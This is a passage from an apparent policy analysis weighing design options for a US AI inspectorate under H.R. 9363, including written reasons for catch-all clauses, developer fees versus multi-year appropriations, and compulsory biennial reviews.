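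**Written reasons when the agency uses a catch-all clause.** H.R. 9363 has several catch-all clauses and doesn't require the director to explain their use. If the director had to write a paragraph naming the hazard, the evidence and the work that will be delayed, legislators could check the reasons. This requirement would be most useful if it also covered refusals of serious requests. The director under mandate A could then still ignore self-harm linked to chatbots, for example, but would have to explain why.

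This is probably the cheapest of the designs and one of the easiest to evade, since an official can paste the same paragraph into every decision. It could also slow the response to an emergency, so a sensible rule would let inspectors start at once and give them 30 days to publish their reasons, with any dangerous details in a secret annex for the committee.

**Independent funding.** A yearly fee on developers would protect the inspectorate from budget cuts by hostile legislators. If five developers split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year. Even the smallest company subject to the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would be spending at least $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so the fee would be at most about 0.6% of that. But each company would supply a fifth of the inspectorate's income and could threaten to withhold it. To prevent this, the law should fix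 the fee in advance and require companies to pay it whatever the inspectorate finds.

Fees would also weaken the legislature's strongest control over the agency, the power to withhold its money. Congress could instead fund several years at once from taxes. That would avoid dependence on developers and let the center offer experts longer contracts, but legislators could still refuse the next grant.

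**Scheduled review.** H.R. 9363 would expire after five years, and it allows but does not require the commerce secretary to study whether the center should move or get more authority. A compulsory review every two years would suit a list of AI hazards better, because members of Congress were already adding to the list before the bill left committee. The review could examine the hazards, metrics and budget together, which would make it harder to add work without funding it.

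Every review takes staff away from testing and gives developers another opportunity to lobby for a weaker law. If the mandate ended unless the legislature renewed it, opponents could win by delaying the vote. It is safer to keep the mandate in force during the review and require the legislature to vote on the reviewers' recommendations by a set date. Legislators could still reject the recommendations, but they would have to do so in public.
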